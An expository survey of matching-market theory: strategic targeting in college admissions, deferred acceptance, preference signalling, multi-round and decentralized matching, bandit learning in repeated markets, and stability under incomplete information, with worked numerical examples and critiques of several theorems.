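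Two equally popular colleges therefore can't both use the same simple cutoff in equilibrium. If they did, all the students just above the cutoff would have two offers, and those just below it would have none. One college could then drop a few students just above the cutoff and admit enough from just below it to keep expected enrolment the same. The new students would be almost as good and certain to come, so the loss in quality would be negligible compared with the reduction in uncertainty. Colleges thus avoid good students whom their rivals want and admit weaker ones whom their rivals overlook, which Che and Koh call strategic targeting.

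In one of their numerical examples, each college has room for 32% of the students, the penalty is 20, and between 40% and 90% of students prefer A, depending on the state. Scores are evenly spread. The equilibrium is:

| Score | College A admits | College B admits |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.82 | All | All |
| 0.79 to 0.82 | None | All |
| 0.59 to 0.79 | Some | Some |
| 0.47 to 0.59 | None | All |
| Below 0.47 | None | None |

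In the middle band, each college admits a random fraction of the students at each score, chosen so that the other college is indifferent about admitting them. Che and Koh suggest that real colleges might get the same effect by selecting on activities they don't really care about. In other equilibria, the colleges divide these students between them exactly, but the coordination this would take seems unlikely.

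Some students do worse because their scores are higher. With the rounded thresholds above, Che and Koh's formulas imply that about 91% of students just below 0.79 get offers from both colleges, but none of those just above it do. A leaves these students to B, so those who prefer A lose the chance to go there. Che and Koh call this the curse of the second-best. Similarly, everyone just below 0.59 gets an offer from B, but about 37% of those just above 0.59 get no offer because each college expects the other to want them. The very best students still get both offers because colleges consider them worth the risk.

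Targeting does not always occur. When between 71% and 86% of students prefer A, with the other numbers unchanged, Che and Koh find an equilibrium in which both colleges use ordinary cutoffs, about 0.62 for A and 0.41 for B. They prove that targeting must occur if the colleges are similar enough in popularity and randomize wherever both are willing to.

Che and Koh also study colleges that value essays or other qualities that their rivals judge separately. These colleges can avoid competing for the same students by giving such qualities too much weight and shared test scores too little. The oracle set does this too, and generalizes their result to more colleges. For the same reason, a college has a motive to favour applicants who show special interest in it, even if it doesn't value loyalty for its own sake. These applicants are likely to enrol even in years when the college is unpopular,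 so a smaller share of their acceptances falls in years when it is too full.

### Remedies and who loses from them

One remedy is to let each student apply to only one of the two colleges. Everyone who gets an offer then accepts it, so the colleges can safely admit applicants in order of score, but the students have to strategize instead. In Che and Koh's example, each college has room for 40% of the students, and A is more popular on average. Some students who slightly prefer A apply to B because it is easier to get into. Even so, in one of the two states only 30% of students apply to B, which has empty seats while A turns applicants away.

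Waiting lists let colleges correct their mistakes, but a college that waits may lose its next-best candidates. Che and Koh add a third, less popular college and show that, in a symmetric equilibrium, the two popular ones can't both begin by admitting their best acceptable candidates. Students just below that group may accept the third college's offer instead of waiting, so each popular college has a reason to skip some of its top candidates and secure some of these students early.

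Deferred acceptance removes the uncertainty. Colleges fill their seats exactly, and no student has justified envy. Because the colleges in this model rank students alike, reporting truthfully is also an equilibrium for them in every state. In the 2016 published version, Che and Koh still conclude that some colleges may be worse off under deferred acceptance than in a decentralized market.

In their numerical example, moving to deferred acceptance hurts the less popular college, B. Each college has room for 45% of the students, the penalty is 5, and between 60% and 100% of students prefer A. The move raises A's payoff from 0.283 to 0.321 but lowers B's from 0.180 to 0.174, because B no longer enrols some of the good students whom A used to pass over. The colleges' combined payoff rises, so A could in principle compensate B.

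Whether a college loses under deferred acceptance depends on more than its popularity. In the market with two students and one seat at each college, Che and Koh describe an equilibrium in which one college always makes its offer to the better student and the other always avoids her. The first college always gets her, even when she would rather go to the other. Under deferred acceptance it would get her only when she preferred it, which is half the time. Che and Koh suggest that opposition from colleges in this position may help explain why admissions remain decentralized in many countries.

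## Limited offers, several rounds and repeated markets

A college that can freely make any number of offers in a single round loses little by trying for students it will probably not get. Many employers and colleges have less freedom. A committee has a fixed number of interview slots, a telephone offer ties up a job until the candidate replies, and a college that fills its class over several rounds may lose good applicants between rounds.

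### When an offer uses up a chance

Take an employer with one job. Its favourite candidate is worth u₁ and accepts with probability π. Another candidate is worth less, u₂, but would accept today. If the favourite refuses, the employer has to hire from whoever is left, and the best of them is worth w. Approaching the favourite first is therefore worth πu₁ + (1 − π)w, which beats u₂ only if

π > (u₂ − w)/(u₁ − w).

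With u₁ = 1.8 and u₂ = 1.2, the favourite is worth approaching in these cases:

| Value of the best candidate left after a refusal (w) | π must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0 |

When w is 0, the employer has only one chance, so it should compare expected utilities, as in the one-offer version of the three-student example. When w is 1.2, the safer candidate is still available after a refusal, so the employer loses nothing by trying its favourite first. The same is true under deferred acceptance for an employer with one job. Most markets without a clearinghouse fall between these two cases.

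On the clinical psychologists' selection day, for example, a candidate could keep an employer waiting while she hoped for a better offer. For *Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing* (1997), Alvin Roth and Xiaolin Xing watched the directors of one internship programme fill five positions. The directors made their first offers to the candidates they had ranked 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12. Candidates 3, 5 and 12 had indicated they would accept immediately, and the directors thought 1 and 2 were good enough to be worth the risk. They passed over candidate 4 because they did not want to tie up a position with someone who might hold the offer all day.

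Congestion makes straightforward offers unsafe because w falls while an employer waits for an answer. Interviews carry the same risk, since a committee can't reuse a slot it gave to someone who goes elsewhere.

### Signals of interest

An employer could approach more of its favourite candidates if it knew which were likely to accept. Candidates can tell it, but a candidate could assure every employer that it was her first choice. Limiting the number of signals each candidate can send makes them more believable. Since 2006 the American Economic Association has let each candidate in the market for new economics PhDs send a signal of interest to at most two departments.

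Peter Coles, Alexey Kushnir and Muriel Niederle analysed such a system in *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets* (2013). In their model, each firm can make one offer and each worker can send one signal. They found that signals increase the expected number of matches and workers' welfare, but may leave firms better or worse off.

The three-student example shows how a signal can help a single college, holding its rivals' behaviour fixed. The college can make one offer. Student A is worth 1.8 and accepts with probability 0.25, and student C is worth 1.2 and always accepts. Suppose the college is A's first choice with probability 0.2, in which case she signals to it and would certainly accept. An offer to A is then worth 1.8 if she signals. If she doesn't, her chance of accepting falls to about 0.06 and an offer to her is worth about 0.11. The college therefore makes its offer to A if she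 signals and to C if she doesn't, which raises its expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.32.

The college can safely approach this favourite only if she sends the signal. A student who does not send one becomes less attractive to the college than she was before signals existed, so the college still passes over favourites, though it chooses better which ones to pass over.

### Several rounds with final acceptances

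Dai and Jordan's multi-stage model divides admissions into several rounds. In each round, colleges with free seats make offers to students who are still available and haven't refused them. A student has to accept or refuse at once, without knowing what offers will come later, and an acceptance is final.

Dai and Jordan use the rankings from Roth's four-student example to show that straightforward behaviour is not a dominant strategy here. Each college makes as many offers as it has free seats.

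1. If everyone follows their ranking, c1 approaches s1 and s2, c2 approaches s1, and c3 approaches s3.
2. Student s1 prefers c1 to c2 and accepts it. Student s2 has no other offer and also accepts c1, although she likes c2 best.
3. In the second round c2 finds only s4, who is worth 1.5 to it.

If c2 skips s1 and approaches s2 straight away, s2 accepts, and c2 gets a student worth 2.5. Under deferred acceptance, c2 could have tried s1 first without harm, because s2 would have held c1's offer only tentatively and dropped it for c2's.

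#### The penalty on uncertain acceptance

For each round, Dai and Jordan adjust the payoff formula they use for a single round. The college chooses the list that maximizes

Σ(v + e)(π − ηh) − γ · max{expected enrolment − q, 0},

where expected enrolment includes students who accepted in earlier rounds. The new term h is half the difference between a student's highest and lowest acceptance probabilities across the possible states. The weight η is positive in every round except the last, where it is zero. Dividing by π gives a student's value per expected seat:

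(v + e)(1 − ηh/π).

Dai and Jordan call h/π the student's uncertainty level. In the 60-seat example, contested students are worth 1.5 and accept with probability 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the year, so h is 0.3. If the college uses the average probability of 0.5, contested students have an uncertainty level of 0.6. Uncontested students are worth 1.4 and always accept, so their uncertainty level is zero. The college ranks uncontested students first when 1.5(1 − 0.6η) is below 1.4, that is, when η exceeds 1/9.

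The penalty arises from what Dai and Jordan call the hierarchical structure of the market. They assume that a college's best available student in the next round is worth less to it than its best available student now, and likewise for the second best and so on. Good students accept other offers while the college waits for replies. An empty seat is therefore a partial loss, because the college can still fill it, but only with a worse student. Che and Koh's analysis of waiting lists relies on the same mechanism.

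Whether the college should approach contested students first depends on how much worse the later students are. We can add a second round to the 60-seat example, in which the college fills any empty seats with students who are worth w and certain to accept. By then, the contested students it didn't approach have gone elsewhere. If the college begins with offers to 75 contested students, the first round fills its class in a popular year but leaves 45 seats empty in an unpopular one. Its average payoff is 56.25 + 22.5w. If it begins with offers to 60 uncontested students, its payoff is 84 and it needs no second round.

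| Value of students left in round two (w) | 75 contested students first | 60 uncontested students first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 87.75 | 84 |
| 1.2 | 83.25 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 74.25 | 84 |

With a single round, the college did best to pass over all its favourites. If there is a second round and the students still available in it are worth more than about 1.23, the college does better to start with its favourites, because it can learn how popular it is before making further offers. If most of the uncontested students have accepted other places by then, the college again does better to target them early. A waiting list therefore makes straightforward offers safer only if good applicants are still willing to come when the college turns to it.

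In Theorem 1 of the multi-stage paper, Dai and Jordan state that a suitable η exists, but the theorem includes no method for calculating it. They advise a larger value when competition is intense, and their algorithm takes η as an input. In their simulated admissions, they set it to 0.1 for the first round. At that value, the college in the example would still rank contested students first, at 1.41 against 1.40, and if w were 0.8 it would lose almost 10 compared with targeting. The proof also replaces a condition on the college's total payoff with a simpler restriction meant to guarantee it, so it supports the direction of the adjustment better than the claim that the resulting list is optimal.

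#### Who gains from targeting

Dai and Jordan use this rule to show that a student is more likely to have justified envy when her uncertainty level is higher, and that the number of students with justified envy rises with η. Since a positive η also raises the college's payoff, by Theorem 1, they conclude that there is a trade-off between welfare and fairness. In a market with two rounds, colleges would target steady students in the first and make straightforward offers in the second, when no later round remains.

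"Welfare" here means the payoff of the college that adopts the strategy. In one simulation, two popular colleges compete while a third, less popular one admits students they leave. When the first college switches from straightforward offers to targeting, its payoff rises and its main rival's falls. The result gives each college a reason to target, but it does not show that colleges as a group are better off when all of them do. A larger η also does not always help a college, because a heavy enough penalty would make it give up excellent students for a trivial gain in certainty.

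Dai and Jordan also claim that colleges do better with several rounds than with one. In the four-student example, this is true of c2, which would get nobody in a single round but gets s4 in the second round. Their general proof is that a college can make the same offers in the first round as in a single round, and the same students will accept because they don't know what might come later.

But another of their examples shows why students might not accept the same offers as before. Four colleges with one seat each make offers according to their rankings, and student A4's only offer in the first round comes from the college she likes least. If she accepts, she must stay there. If she refuses, her second choice makes her an offer in the next round, and the college she turned down loses its favourite student, whom it would have enrolled had there been only one round. So the proof holds if students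 accept the same offers as before and rival colleges make the same ones, but a second round gives both a reason to change.

### Delay and private information

If students could hold offers, c2 could have approached s1 safely. Holding offers takes time, however, and a later match may be worth less. In *Strategic Decentralized Matching*, Ferdowsian, Niederle and Yariv (2025) ask when a market with open offers reaches a stable matching even though everyone behaves strategically. Each firm in their model has one job and can have one offer outstanding. A worker can accept, reject or hold an offer, and everyone sees who has matched or left. A match made one period later is worth a fraction δ as much.

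They assume that preferences are aligned. In any group of firms and workers, some firm and some worker are then each other's first choice within the group. This is the case, for example, if all firms rank the workers alike, or if a firm and a worker always share what they produce in the same proportions. As in the markets that Fernandez and colleagues start from, there is then only one stable matching. Under this assumption, their main results are:

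| Others' preferences | Delay | Is the stable matching an equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Free or costly | Yes |
| Unknown | Free (δ = 1) | Yes, if everyone imitates deferred acceptance |
| Unknown | Costly (δ < 1) | Yes, if every aligned set of preferences is possible and participants are patient enough; otherwise it can fail |

Even in the first case, firms don't necessarily make offers in order of preference. A firm that knows its favourite worker will go to a rival can skip that worker and go straight to its stable partner, which saves a period without changing the matching.

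#### A two-by-two example

Problems arise when a firm is unsure whether its favourite will go to a rival. *Decentralized Matching with Aligned Preferences* (Niederle and Yariv, 2009) shows this with two possible markets. Each number is what a match is worth to both partners.

| | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 3 | 6 |
| f2 | 4 | 7 in market 1, 5 in market 2 |

Market 1 has probability p. Firm f2 and worker w2 can tell from their own utilities which market they are in, but f1 and w1 can't. In market 1, f2 and w2 are each other's favourites, so f1 is matched with w1 in the stable matching. In market 2, f1 and w2 are each other's favourites, so f2 is matched with w1.

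If f1 imitates deferred acceptance, it approaches w2 first. In market 2, w2 accepts, which is worth 6 to f1. In market 1, w2 goes to f2, and f1 hires w1 a period later, which is worth 3δ. Firm f1 could instead approach w1 first. In market 1, w1 accepts at once, which is worth 3. In market 2, w1 refuses because she has a better offer from f2, which knows that it can't get w2. Firm f1 then hires w2 a period later, which is worth 6δ.

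| f1's first offer | Market 1 | Market 2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| To w2, its favourite | 3δ | 6 | 3pδ + 6(1 − p) |
| To w1 | 3 | 6δ | 3p + 6(1 − p)δ |

Approaching w1 first gives f1 (1 − δ)(9p − 6) more, which is a gain whenever p > 2/3 and δ < 1. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, for example, f1 gets 3.48 instead of 3.36.

The deviation works only if w1 accepts f1's early offer in market 1, although she would rather have f2. Niederle and Yariv add further possible markets that give her a reason to accept. In one of them, w1's utilities are the same as in market 1, but f1 ranks her first and f2 is about to hire w2. If firms follow their rankings, this is the only situation in which w1 would get an early offer from f1. She therefore concludes that f2 won't make her an offer, and accepts. So f1 doesn't risk being matched with w1 when it could have had w2. With six possible markets in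 all, Niederle and Yariv prove that no equilibrium always produces the stable matching if p exceeds 2/3 and δ lies between 4/5 and 1.

Firm f1 gains only time here, so its gain shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. Ferdowsian and colleagues give an example with three firms and three workers in which a firm gains a better partner, so the gain remains even when δ is close to 1. Worker w1 can't tell two markets apart. In one, f1 is her stable partner and makes her an offer at the start. In the other, f3 is her stable partner, but it first makes an offer to another worker and makes one to w1 a period later. If w1 accepts f1's offer whenever it is her only one, f1 can make the same offer in the second market and hire her before f3 makes its offer. Firm f1 then gets 5 instead of the 4 it would get from its stable partner, and w1 loses the job at f3, which is worth 6 to her.

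A wider range of possible preferences can deter a patient firm from making early offers to less preferred workers. If every aligned set of preferences has some chance of occurring, w1 can't infer from the timing of an offer that nothing better is coming, so she has reason to hold it. An early offer to a less preferred worker is then risky for the firm, since she might accept in a market where it could have hired someone better. If the firm is patient, that lasting loss outweighs the time saved. However, the theorem sets no minimum on these probabilities. If the markets in which an early offer harms the firm are very unlikely, participants may have to be extremely patient for the result to apply.

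Ferdowsian and colleagues also show that unstable equilibria can exist under the same conditions. If one market is far more likely than the rest, each firm may approach the partner it would have in that market, and anyone left unmatched may give up at once. Presenting the earlier work, Niederle and Yariv (2011) added that stable outcomes may be harder to reach when workers have to answer immediately, because holding an offer conveys information that refusing it doesn't. Ferdowsian and colleagues report that their qualitative results still hold when workers must answer immediately.

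#### Offers in random order

*Incentives in Decentralized Random Matching Markets* (Pais 2008) studies a market in which chance decides which firm can act next, as when it depends on whose telephone call gets through. In the working version (Pais 2005), a worker who receives an offer holds the better of that offer and her current job. A firm can drop its worker or approach someone else, but never approaches the same worker twice. There is no penalty for delay. Because the outcome can depend on the order of moves, Pais uses an ordinal notion of equilibrium, like that of Ehlers and Massó.

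Pais proves that equilibria exist in which firms make offers in the order of a list, though not necessarily their true ranking. If following the true ranking is a best reply for firms, every equilibrium outcome is stable, but the theorem does not establish that this condition holds.

Straightforward offers also don't guarantee firms a good result. If all participants start unmatched, every stable matching can arise in an equilibrium where firms follow their true rankings. In the two-by-two market where each worker prefers the firm that ranks her second, both workers can refuse their first offer. Each firm then makes an offer to its second choice, and both workers get their favourite firm.

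### Markets that repeat

Participants in these markets know what they want, but a firm that hires freelancers through a website every week may have to learn which ones it prefers by trying them. Computer scientists treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and must balance trying new ones against using the best found so far. In a matching market, rivals may also take an option before the player can.

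The usual measure of success is regret, the difference between what a participant would have earned by matching with a stable partner in every round and what it actually earned. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Lydia Liu, Feng Ruan, Horia Mania and Michael Jordan, 2021) gives an algorithm for the side that makes offers. Each round, a firm considers only workers who would have preferred it to the partner they had in the previous round. It makes an offer to the one with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the firm's average reward from her so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. With some probability it repeats its last offer instead, so that firms don't endlessly change places.

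If all workers rank the firms alike, regret under this algorithm grows only in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds; log T doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. Liu and colleagues show that the algorithm is also incentive compatible in this case, meaning that a single firm has little to gain by deviating while the others follow it. A firm can't affect rivals that workers rank above it, because those rivals win every contest with it. It can profit only from their mistakes, which become rare as they learn.

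Liu and colleagues show that, with general preferences, deviating can be beneficial. The two-by-two market shows how large the gain could be. Suppose f1 values w1 at 1 and w2 at 0.6, and the market has settled on the matching that workers prefer, in which f1 has w2 and f2 has w1. Neither firm's favourite would leave her current partner for it, so under the algorithm both firms stay with their current workers, but f1 can do better by deviating.

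1. It stops making offers to w2, who is left without a partner.
2. Firm f2 sees that w2, its favourite, is now free and approaches her.
3. Worker w1 is then free, and f1 hires her.

If this takes two rounds, f1 gives up 1.2 and then earns 0.4 more in every round. It recovers the loss after three rounds and gains nearly 400 over a thousand. Yet its regret before the deviation was zero when measured against the worse of its two stable partners. So even if an algorithm guarantees low regret against that benchmark, a firm may still gain by departing from the algorithm.

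*Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings* (Rasoul Etesami and R. Srikant, 2025) describes a one-round game whose pure Nash equilibria are exactly the stable matchings. In that game, neither firm in the example can gain by changing a single offer. Firm f1 profits through a sequence of moves, accepting a temporary loss to change what f2 does next. The paper also gives learning rules that need no coordination and whose regret grows like log T in markets with a suitable hierarchy. These results assume that everyone follows the rules.

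#### Incentive compatibility against fixed algorithms

*Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which both sides learn. In each round, a job applicant interviews at two or more firms and applies to one of them. The firm can hire its best applicant or leave the job empty for that round. One interview is at the firm where the applicant means to apply, and another rotates through all the firms, so she keeps learning about each one without giving up a match. In most of the settings studied, two interviews per round are enough to keep total regret below a fixed bound, however long the market runs.

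In this model, a firm that discovers it has ranked two applicants wrongly may be unable to tell the one it rejected, who has stopped applying. By leaving the job open for a round, the firm shows everyone that something has changed, and applicants reconsider. This is the same move that f1 used for profit. Mirfakhar and colleagues note that firms with nothing left to learn may also want to reject applicants to steer the market towards a stable matching they prefer.

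They introduce incentive compatibility with the familiar question of whether one participant can gain by deviating if everyone else follows a fixed algorithm. But their formal definition doesn't involve deviation. It says that a rule is incentive compatible for one side if, when everyone on both sides complies, the market converges to the stable matching that is best for that side.

| Notion | What the others do | What honesty or compliance must achieve |
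|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Anything | At least as much as any alternative |
| Best reply to fixed algorithms | Follow the prescribed rules | At least as much as any alternative |
| Definition of Mirfakhar and colleagues | Follow the prescribed rules | The side's best stable matching, if all comply |

If the market has only one stable matching, their algorithms meet this definition for both sides once the market converges, because that matching is the best stable one for everyone. Mirfakhar and colleagues argue that a deviator therefore has no better stable matching to aim for. Their argument doesn't cover a participant who keeps the market from converging, or who earns more before it converges. If there are several stable matchings, their algorithms can fail the definition by converging to the wrong one. This alone doesn't prove that anybody would gain by deviating, because it may be that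 no single participant can move the market to a better matching.

Dominance is a much stronger requirement than either of the other notions. Firm f1 gains from its manoeuvre because f2's algorithm responds to a free worker. If f2 instead approached w1 in every round, f1 would lose 0.6 each time it left w2 alone and would never get w1. In that case f1 should stay with w2 from the start, even though it should let her go when f2 uses the algorithm. No strategy is best against both versions of f2, so no learning rule can be dominant for f1 in this market.

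## Individual rationality and stability as statements of belief

Dai and Jordan claim that colleges can safely follow their true rankings and that CDM produces a stable matching, one that no college and student would want to undo. The second claim depends on an unusual definition of individual rationality.

In the ordinary sense, a matching is individually rational if nobody would do better alone. No student attends a college she would rather refuse, and no firm employs a worker it would rather do without. Checking this often takes no beliefs about anyone. Liu, Mailath and colleagues (2013), in *Stable Matching with Incomplete Information*, assume that a firm observes the quality of the worker it employs, so it can simply compare what she is worth with what it pays her. (The first author is the economist Qingmin Liu, not the Lydia Liu of the bandit paper.)

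When a firm can't observe what a worker will produce, whether employing her is individually rational depends on the firm's beliefs. Suppose it pays her 3, and she produces either 2 or 6. Employing her is individually rational if the firm thinks the chance of 6 is at least a quarter. Liu (2023), in *Matching with Incomplete Information*, argues that a theory should derive this belief from what the firm can infer from the matching, rather than assume it, for instance by having the firm expect the worst.

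### When one more offer is worth making

Dai and Jordan apply the term to offers instead of matches. Take a college with quota q that expects N acceptances from the offers already on its list, and a further student who is worth less to it than anyone on the list. She is acceptable if and only if

(v + e)π ≥ γ · max{N + π − q, 0}.

The left side is the college's expected utility from the student, and the right side is the expected penalty from adding her. The college knows her value, its quota and the penalty, but it has to estimate π and N. Rivals' offers to her lower π, and their offers to students already on the college's list lower N. So a college may call a student unacceptable because of what it believes about other colleges, rather than because it has a low opinion of her.

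In an invented example, a college has 50 seats, expects 49.6 acceptances and faces a penalty of 2 for each student over capacity. The next student on its ranking is worth 1 to the college.

| Belief about rivals | π | Expected utility | Expected penalty | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They will compete for her | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | Yes |
| They will not | 1 | 1 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | No |

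She is worth the same in both rows, but in the second she is unacceptable because her probability of coming is above the break-even value of 0.8. The forecast for the rest of the class matters just as much. If π stays at 0.5, she becomes unacceptable once N rises above 49.75, which takes a 0.3% increase in the forecast.

Eagerness can count against a student because the penalty depends on expected enrolment. Suppose instead that the college is penalized for actual over-enrolment and students decide independently. One more offer then adds a penalty of γ only if she accepts and the others have filled the class, so the expected penalty is γπ times the probability that the others fill it. Her own π cancels, and she is acceptable if her value is at least γ times that probability. In the example, the college should make her an offer if it thinks the probability that the others will fill all 50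 seats is at most one half. Beliefs about rivals still matter, but only through the other students' decisions.

### An empty seat in market S4

Dai and Jordan test their definition on a small market they call S4. It has three students, A1, A2 and A3, and three colleges, P1, P2 and P3, with one seat each and a penalty of 5. Each cell gives a student's value to the college, followed by the college's estimate of her chance of accepting.

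| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3 (0.43) | 2 (0.29) | 2.5 (1) |
| P2 | 2 (0.69) | 2.5 (1) | 3 (0) |
| P3 | 2 (1) | 2.5 (0.22) | 3 (0.35) |
| Student's ranking of colleges | P3, P2, P1 | P2, P1, P3 | P1, P3, P2 |

The estimates come from 2,000 practice rounds in which each college made a random number of offers in order of value. CDM then recommends that each college make two offers. P1 approaches A1 and A3, while P2 and P3 each approach A2 and A3.

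A1 receives an offer only from P1 and accepts it, although P1 is her last choice. A2 chooses P2 and A3 chooses P1, their favourites. P1 now has two students for one seat. Together they are worth 5.5, so P1 nets 0.5 after the penalty of 5. P3 has no students. A1 prefers P3 to P1, and P3 prefers her to an empty seat, so they are a blocking pair by the classical definition.

The new condition removes this pair. P3 expects 0.35 + 0.22 = 0.57 acceptances from its two offers. Adding A1, who is certain to accept, would raise the total to 1.57. The expected penalty would then be 5 × 0.57 = 2.85, which exceeds the utility of 2. A1 is therefore unacceptable to P3, so Dai and Jordan classify the outcome as stable.

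They acknowledge that the offers are not an equilibrium, which already counted against the claim of dominance. Two separate changes show how much the colleges lose.

| Offers | P1 gets | P2 gets | P3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As CDM recommends | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| P1 approaches only A1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| P3 also approaches A1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Either change helps both P1 and P3, leaves P2 no worse off, and leads to a matching that is stable in the classical sense. P2 and A2 are matched to each other in every stable matching here, and the other four participants form a copy of the two-by-two market, in which each college's favourite student prefers the other college. P1's change produces the stable matching that colleges prefer, and P3's produces the one that students prefer. CDM's outcome isn't a matching in Gale and Shapley's sense, because P1 exceeds its quota.

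P3's mistake is in its beliefs, which average over practice rounds in which rivals sometimes made no offers to A2 and A3. Given the offers its rivals actually make, both students are certain to refuse P3, so the correct N is 0. A1 then brings a utility of 2 and no penalty, so she is acceptable under the same condition.

Even on its own estimates, P3 would do better with a single offer to A1, which has an expected payoff of 2, than with its two offers, which have an expected payoff of 1.05 + 0.55 = 1.6. The condition covers only adding A1 to the existing list, not replacing the list with her. This is the same difficulty as with very small classes, since P3's best list skips its two favourites.

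The procedure can also work well. In S3, another of Dai and Jordan's markets, the same rule gives every college and every student their second choice. That matching is stable in the classical sense, and no college could gain by changing its offers.

### The stability theorem

Theorem 7 states that CDM yields a stable matching as the number of years of data grows without limit. Stable here means that there are no blocking pairs, not counting pairs in which the college finds the student unacceptable. The proof starts from the assumption that a college and a student form a blocking pair, and has two cases.

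1. The college prefers the student to someone it has enrolled. Since it made offers down its true ranking, it must have made her one too. She turned it down for a college she likes better, so she has no wish to switch.
2. The college has an empty seat and the student has no college. It can't have made her an offer, or she would have accepted. By the condition, it must have found her unacceptable.

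The first case is sound and needs no data. Any college that makes offers strictly in order of its true ranking avoids this kind of blocking pair, no matter how badly it estimates acceptance probabilities.

The second case is weaker. As written, it doesn't cover P3 and A1, because A1 already has a college, though she likes it less than P3. This is easy to fix because the same reasoning applies to a student who would leave her current college. A more serious problem is that CDM can pass over students who satisfy the condition. Suppose a college with one seat and a penalty of 3 knows every probability exactly.

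| Student | Score | Fit | Value | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The cutoff rule first selects X. Adding Y would increase utility by 1.4 but the penalty by 1.5, so the rule stops and the college makes an offer only to X. Adding Z instead would raise expected acceptances only to 0.9, which incurs no penalty, so Z is acceptable. If X refuses and Z prefers this college to wherever she ends up, Z and the college form a blocking pair that the condition does not rule out. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and more data would not make it true.

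The problem disappears if expected enrollment from the offers on the list exactly equals the college's capacity. Any further student then adds γπ to the penalty and less than that to utility, so everyone below the cutoff is unacceptable. But then the second half of the theorem holds almost by definition, because the students who are unacceptable under the condition are exactly those the rule leaves out. A college with 50 seats and an expected enrollment of exactly 50 will still have an empty seat in roughly half of all years, because individual students' decisions vary. In each of those years, every student below the cutoff who would have preferred that college forms a classical blocking pair with it.

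### After the students reply

Gale and Shapley's definition concerns what people will do once they see the result. By then P3 knows that no student has accepted, so it no longer needs to estimate how many will. If it keeps a waiting list, it can call A1. She then moves to her first choice, P1 no longer has an extra student, and the market reaches the matching that students prefer.

Dai and Jordan write that a college may find after the match that it has room and that a student would like to come, but the rules of a single-round market prevent the two from acting on this. Their example is the "letter of intent" that some high school athletes sign to commit to a college, which prohibits them from negotiating with any other.

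Where such rules bind, the outcome will last because people are forbidden to change it, even if they want to. The same rules would preserve any outcome, however bad the offers that led to it. Dai and Jordan don't apply this reasoning to the alternative they criticize. If a college ranks students by expected utility, passes over its favourite because she seems unlikely to come, and she ends up with no college, they count the two as a blocking pair and the matching as unstable. But a binding letter of intent or a closed market would stop that pair just as effectively.

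What the theorem can promise is therefore limited. At the moment of making its offers, a college that trusts its estimates sees little reason to add anyone to its list. It may see plenty of reason once the replies are in. (Whether A1's envy in S4 is justified is a separate matter of fairness.)

### When a firm cannot judge a worker

Dai and Jordan describe their notion as similar to the one in Liu, Mailath and colleagues (2014), *Stable Matching With Incomplete Information*. In that paper, workers differ in quality, or type. Each worker knows her own type, and everyone knows the firms' types. A firm knows its own worker's type but not other workers' types, although it can see where they work and what they are paid. Firms and workers can agree on any payment.

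A firm that wants to poach a worker therefore has to guess what she is worth. Liu and colleagues avoid choosing a belief for it. They start from a set of outcomes that still count as possible, where an outcome specifies the matching, the payments and every worker's type. A firm and a worker block an outcome if some payment would make the worker better off and would also make the firm better off whatever her type might be. The firm need only consider types that fit three things:

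- the outcomes still in the set
- the type of its own worker, which it has observed
- the fact that the worker in question would accept the payment

The procedure begins with all individually rational outcomes and removes every one that some pair blocks. Firms then have fewer possibilities to worry about, so new pairs may block, and the procedure repeats the removal. The stable outcomes are those it never removes. Every outcome that is stable under complete information survives, so a stable outcome always exists.

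Liu illustrates the procedure with three firms of types 2, 4 and 5 and three workers of types 1, 2 and 3. All the firms know that there is one worker of each type. Before any payment, each partner in a match gets half the product of their types.

| Firm's type | Worker's type | Payment to worker | Worker gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 7 |

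Firm 4 and the worker at firm 5 could both gain by pairing up. If she gave up 0.5 of her share, she would get 3.5 and firm 4 would get 4.5. But firm 4 has to work out who she is.

1. Firm 4 employs the type 3 worker, so the worker at firm 5 is of type 1 or 2. A type 1 worker would also accept the deal, since it would give her 1.5 instead of 0.5, but she would leave firm 4 with only 2.5. Firm 4 can't be certain of gaining, so the outcome survives the first round.
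2. If the worker at firm 5 were of type 1, firm 5 would know that it had the worst worker and that anyone else would be better. It could hire the worker at firm 2 without any payment. That worker would get at least 5 instead of 2, and the firm at least 5 instead of 4.5. Since this pair would block, the first round removes that possibility.
3. In the second round, firm 4 can therefore conclude that the worker is of type 2. It makes its offer, and the procedure removes the outcome in the table.

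Liu and colleagues interpret the rounds as repeated observation of a market. If the same matching appears each time the market opens, firm 4 can learn by considering why firm 5 hasn't replaced its worker.

This reasoning does not always remove the doubt. In another of their examples, a firm of type 1 employs a worker of type 3, and a firm of type 2 employs a worker of type 2. The second firm knows only that the first firm's worker is of type 1 or 3. A match is worth the sum of the two types to the worker and their product to the firm, and nobody makes payments. If the type 3 worker moved to the second firm, she would get 5 instead of 4, and the firm would get 6 instead of 4. But a type 1 worker would also gain exactly 1 by moving, so any payment that attracts one type attracts the other, and a type 1 worker would be worth only 2 to the firm. The firm cannot rule out that the worker is of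 type 1, because the matching would be stable if she were. The mismatch therefore persists, although swapping the workers would raise the total value from 15 to 16.

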